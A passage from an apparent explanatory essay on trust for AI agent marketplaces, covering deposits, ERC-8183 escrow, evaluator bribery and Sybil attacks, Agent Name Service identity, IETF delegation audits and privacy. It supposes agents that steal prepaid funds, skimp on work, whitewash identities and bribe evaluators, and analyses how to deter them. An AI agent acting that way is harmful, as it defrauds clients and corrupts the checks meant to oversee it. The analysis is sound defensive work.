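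Gatta and colleagues found that, among agents that never steal, a larger deposit never increases effort and can reduce it, because it makes the extra business from a better reputation less profitable. A labelling agent deterred from running off with the money might still label less carefully. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, and point out that stablecoins the operator could have lent out are expensive to lock up, while a deposit that earns interest costs much less.

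### Escrow under ERC-8183

A client can also avoid paying until somebody has checked the work. ERC-8183, the escrow proposal mentioned earlier, does this with a contract, here meaning a program on a blockchain that holds the money. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, set out these steps:

1. The client creates a job with a description, a deadline and the address of an evaluator. It can choose the agent now or later.
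2. The client or the agent proposes a price, and the client pays that amount into the contract. After this the client can't withdraw it.
3. The agent does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint of the file.
4. The evaluator approves the work and the contract pays the agent, or the evaluator rejects it and the contract refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

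Escrow doesn't depend on the agent's score. If the evaluator rejects bad labels with probability p and good ones with probability e, an honest agent expects to earn 10(1 − e) − 6 dollars and a cheat expects 10(1 − p). The honest agent earns at least as much as the cheat if p − e is at least 0.6. That gap should be easy to achieve when the job is to label photographs from ten equally common categories. An evaluator could check 20 of the 5,000 photographs and reject the job if it found more than five errors. This would catch nearly every set of random labels and almost never reject an agent that is 98% accurate.

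But the outcome now depends on the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject whatever it likes, and their design has no appeal process. They also let the client act as its own evaluator, which makes it possible for the client to cheat the agent. If the client can inspect the finished labels before deciding, it gains $5 by paying for them and $15 by rejecting them and using them anyway. A rejection leaves the agent without the $6 it spent on computing, so the agent would need to check the client's reputation.

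An outside evaluator can be corrupt too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agent commerce, lists four attacks. An agent can bribe the evaluator, or its operator can secretly run the evaluator as well. An attacker can flood the pool of evaluators with fake identities, or slip in a malicious one just as the client's choice reaches the blockchain. In the labelling example, an agent could offer a bribe of nearly $6 and still do better than by working honestly.

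An evaluator can also harm an honest agent by failing to act. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in another *SoK*, point out that ERC-8183 gives the agent no other route to payment in that case, and the client gets its money back when the deadline passes. None of the 12 systems and standards for agent commerce they assessed fully guarantees that approved work meets its requirements. Seven offer this guarantee with extra assumptions, and five don't offer it at all.

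One remedy is to put the evaluator's money at risk as well. A contributor to the public discussion of *ERC-8183* proposed that evaluators post deposits and that the system choose among them partly at random, with larger deposits improving the chance of selection. A client then couldn't pick a friend as evaluator, and splitting one deposit among many fake evaluators would gain nothing. The deposit must exceed the total bribes the evaluator could accept before anyone noticed, so an evaluator that judges 1,000 labelling jobs at a time might need to risk $6,000.

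Another remedy is to ask several evaluators. In the same discussion, a developer of evaluation software reported a test in which three language models judged 100 prompts. The models agreed on 49 of 50 clear cases and 40 of 50 difficult ones. But two of the three were almost equally strict, so the developer counted only two distinct levels of strictness. Adding evaluators helps much less if they make the same mistakes.

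### Who is behind the agent

A known operator can't shed a bad record by registering a new agent, provided that clients attach the record to the operator. The operator may also face legal action. Nobody will sue over $10, but an operator whose agent cheated 10,000 clients of $10 each has taken $100,000, which may be enough for a regulator to investigate.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is one attempt to establish who is behind an agent. In the original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a registration authority would check the legal entity behind each agent. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) requires less. The authority checks that the applicant controls an internet domain name, issues certificates for the domain and the declared software version, and records the registration in a tamper-evident log. Operators must register again whenever they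 change the software.

This proves who controls a name and which version they declared, but not that the declared version is the one running or that the agent behaves well. It may not reveal the operator either, because a fraudster can register a domain that resembles a supplier's and get a valid certificate for it. An operator can add a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for organisations, and a scoring service could then combine the records of all that operator's agents. But the identifier is optional, and the operators with the most to hide are the least likely to add one.

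Domain names make whitewashing more expensive. If a new one costs $10, that is more than the $6.67 needed to deter the labelling agent from cheating and starting again. However, anyone who owns a domain can create names under it for free, such as labels1.example.com and labels2.example.com. Scores therefore need to be tied to the main domain, although this would unfairly combine the records of unrelated customers on a shared hosting platform.

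Courtney and colleagues also try to stop operators from selling a good record, which owners of ERC-8004 identities can do. The authority checks again who controls the domain at each renewal or new version, and must revoke the old registration if it finds that control has changed. It would probably still miss a secret sale of the operator's passwords.

GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* describes a registry that adds know-your-customer checks, which verify the identity of the agent's provider. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes linking the responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain identity. This would expose undeclared code changes, but code that looks legitimate can still produce bad work.

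The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is discussing how to trace what went wrong when a request passes through several agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's. In their design, the user's software, the agents and the outside services each record their own part, and shared identifiers link the records so that an auditor can find where the request went wrong.

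Such records would help when the labelling agent passes photographs to a subcontractor, but only afterwards. Kühlewind and Birkholz say the design doesn't solve the problem of services that refuse to keep records or operators who all collude. The design is also far from being a standard. The IETF declined a request for a session on the subject in July 2026, but one took place at its November meeting in San Francisco.

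### The privacy objection

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reported that identifying agents was a recurring theme at that meeting, and worried about the privacy of the people they act for. An agent's requests may reveal more than a browsing history does. Someone might ask an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If several services can recognise the same agent, they could piece together what its user is doing.

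An agent can often prove it has permission without revealing who gave it. A seller may need to know that an agent can spend $300 without needing to know whose money it is. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier with each service, encrypting records so that only chosen auditors can read them, and replacing names with opaque codes when records leave an organisation. The organisation keeps the key to those codes, so somebody can still trace the operator after a dispute.

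These measures protect users, but some weaken reputation. If the labelling agent uses a different identifier with every client, it can cheat each one once and still show the next a clean record. Friedman and Resnick's once-only pseudonym is a better compromise because it protects privacy without splitting the operator's record.

Buyers and sellers also need different treatment. A client that pays in advance can't take the labels without paying, so the labelling agent has little reason to ask who the client is. The agent that takes the money must be accountable, and its operator is often a business. An operator that wants to stay anonymous could post a larger deposit instead.

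### Terms for an agent with a low score

Deposits can fall as an agent's standing rises, because reputation takes over part of the work. The table gives the smallest deposit that deters cheating under permanent names, if every theft leads to forfeiture:

| Standing | Future income at stake | Deposit when cheating gains $6 | Deposit when cheating gains $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | $36 | None | $14 |
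| Starting a two-job probation | $2.92 | $3.08 | $47.08 |
| Exhausted | $0 | $6 | $50 |

The deposit has to depend on the size of the job as well as the score. Otherwise an agent could do small jobs until it no longer needed a deposit and then steal from a large one. The score must also be expensive to fake, since nobody should be able to avoid a $6 deposit by buying 26 cents' worth of ratings.

ERC-8183 lets a client apply rules like these by attaching a hook, a separate contract that runs before or after a step in the job. Crapis and colleagues suggest that hooks could block agents below a chosen score or require extra safeguards from them. The operator of a task market wrote in the public discussion that open markets quickly fill up with low-effort work unless something screens the agents. But a hook that blocks low-scoring agents excludes them permanently unless they can get in by posting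 a deposit.

Limiting how much an agent holds at once reduces the damage when other safeguards fail. The client could divide the 5,000 photographs into 50 batches and pay 20 cents in advance for each, checking every batch before paying for the next. The agent could then steal at most 20 cents. The limit doesn't restore the deterrent, but it makes an agent with exhausted trust much safer to hire. It has to cover all the agent's unfinished work, because an agent paid in advance for 500 $1 jobs can still steal $500.

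A marketplace can combine these safeguards to produce the evidence that an excluded agent needs. Suppose it offers the agent rated 41 a series of $1 jobs, and the agent would gain 60 cents by cheating on any one of them. If the agent deposits $1 per job, cheating costs it more than it gains, and the deposit is enough to repay the client in full. Clients who would otherwise never take the risk then have little reason to refuse. An independent evaluator has to decide each case, since a client that could claim the deposit for itself would be tempted to complain about good labels.

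Checking every job this small may cost too much, because an evaluator that charged 20 cents would take half of the agent's 40-cent profit. The marketplace could check one job in five at random and raise the deposit to $3, which keeps the expected penalty at 60 cents and cuts the average cost of checking to 4 cents. It should also choose the clients itself, so the operator can't hire its own agent and collect the good results.

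### Rich operators and honest ones

Differences in wealth made entry fees hard to set in Friedman and Resnick's model, but they matter less for deposits when the gain from cheating is also money. Losing $7 to gain $6 is a bad deal even for a millionaire, so the deposit needn't rise with the operator's wealth to deter cheating.

An honest operator may not have enough money for the deposits. An agent that does 100 jobs an hour and waits a day for each check needs 2,400 deposits of $6, or $14,400. If its operator can borrow at 10% a year, this costs about $4 a day, which is very small compared with a daily profit of $9,600. An operator with only $60 could start with ten jobs a day and, by reinvesting its profits, reach full capacity in about 11 days. But if competition had reduced the profit from $4 a job to 10 cents, reaching full capacity would take about 11 months.

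Deposits favour operators with capital, especially in markets with thin profits, and can even favour dishonest ones. If evaluators catch only half of all thefts, a $6 deposit costs a cheat $3 on average, which is too little to deter it, while an honest operator who can't raise $6 stays out. Doubling the deposit would stop the cheat but exclude more honest operators, whereas better checking could deter cheats without a larger deposit. Escrow may also suit poorer operators because the client supplies the money, but the agent still has to pay for its computing before it earns anything. Payment in small batches reduces both the deposit and the up-front computing bill, and an operator willing to be identified could reasonably ask to post a smaller deposit.
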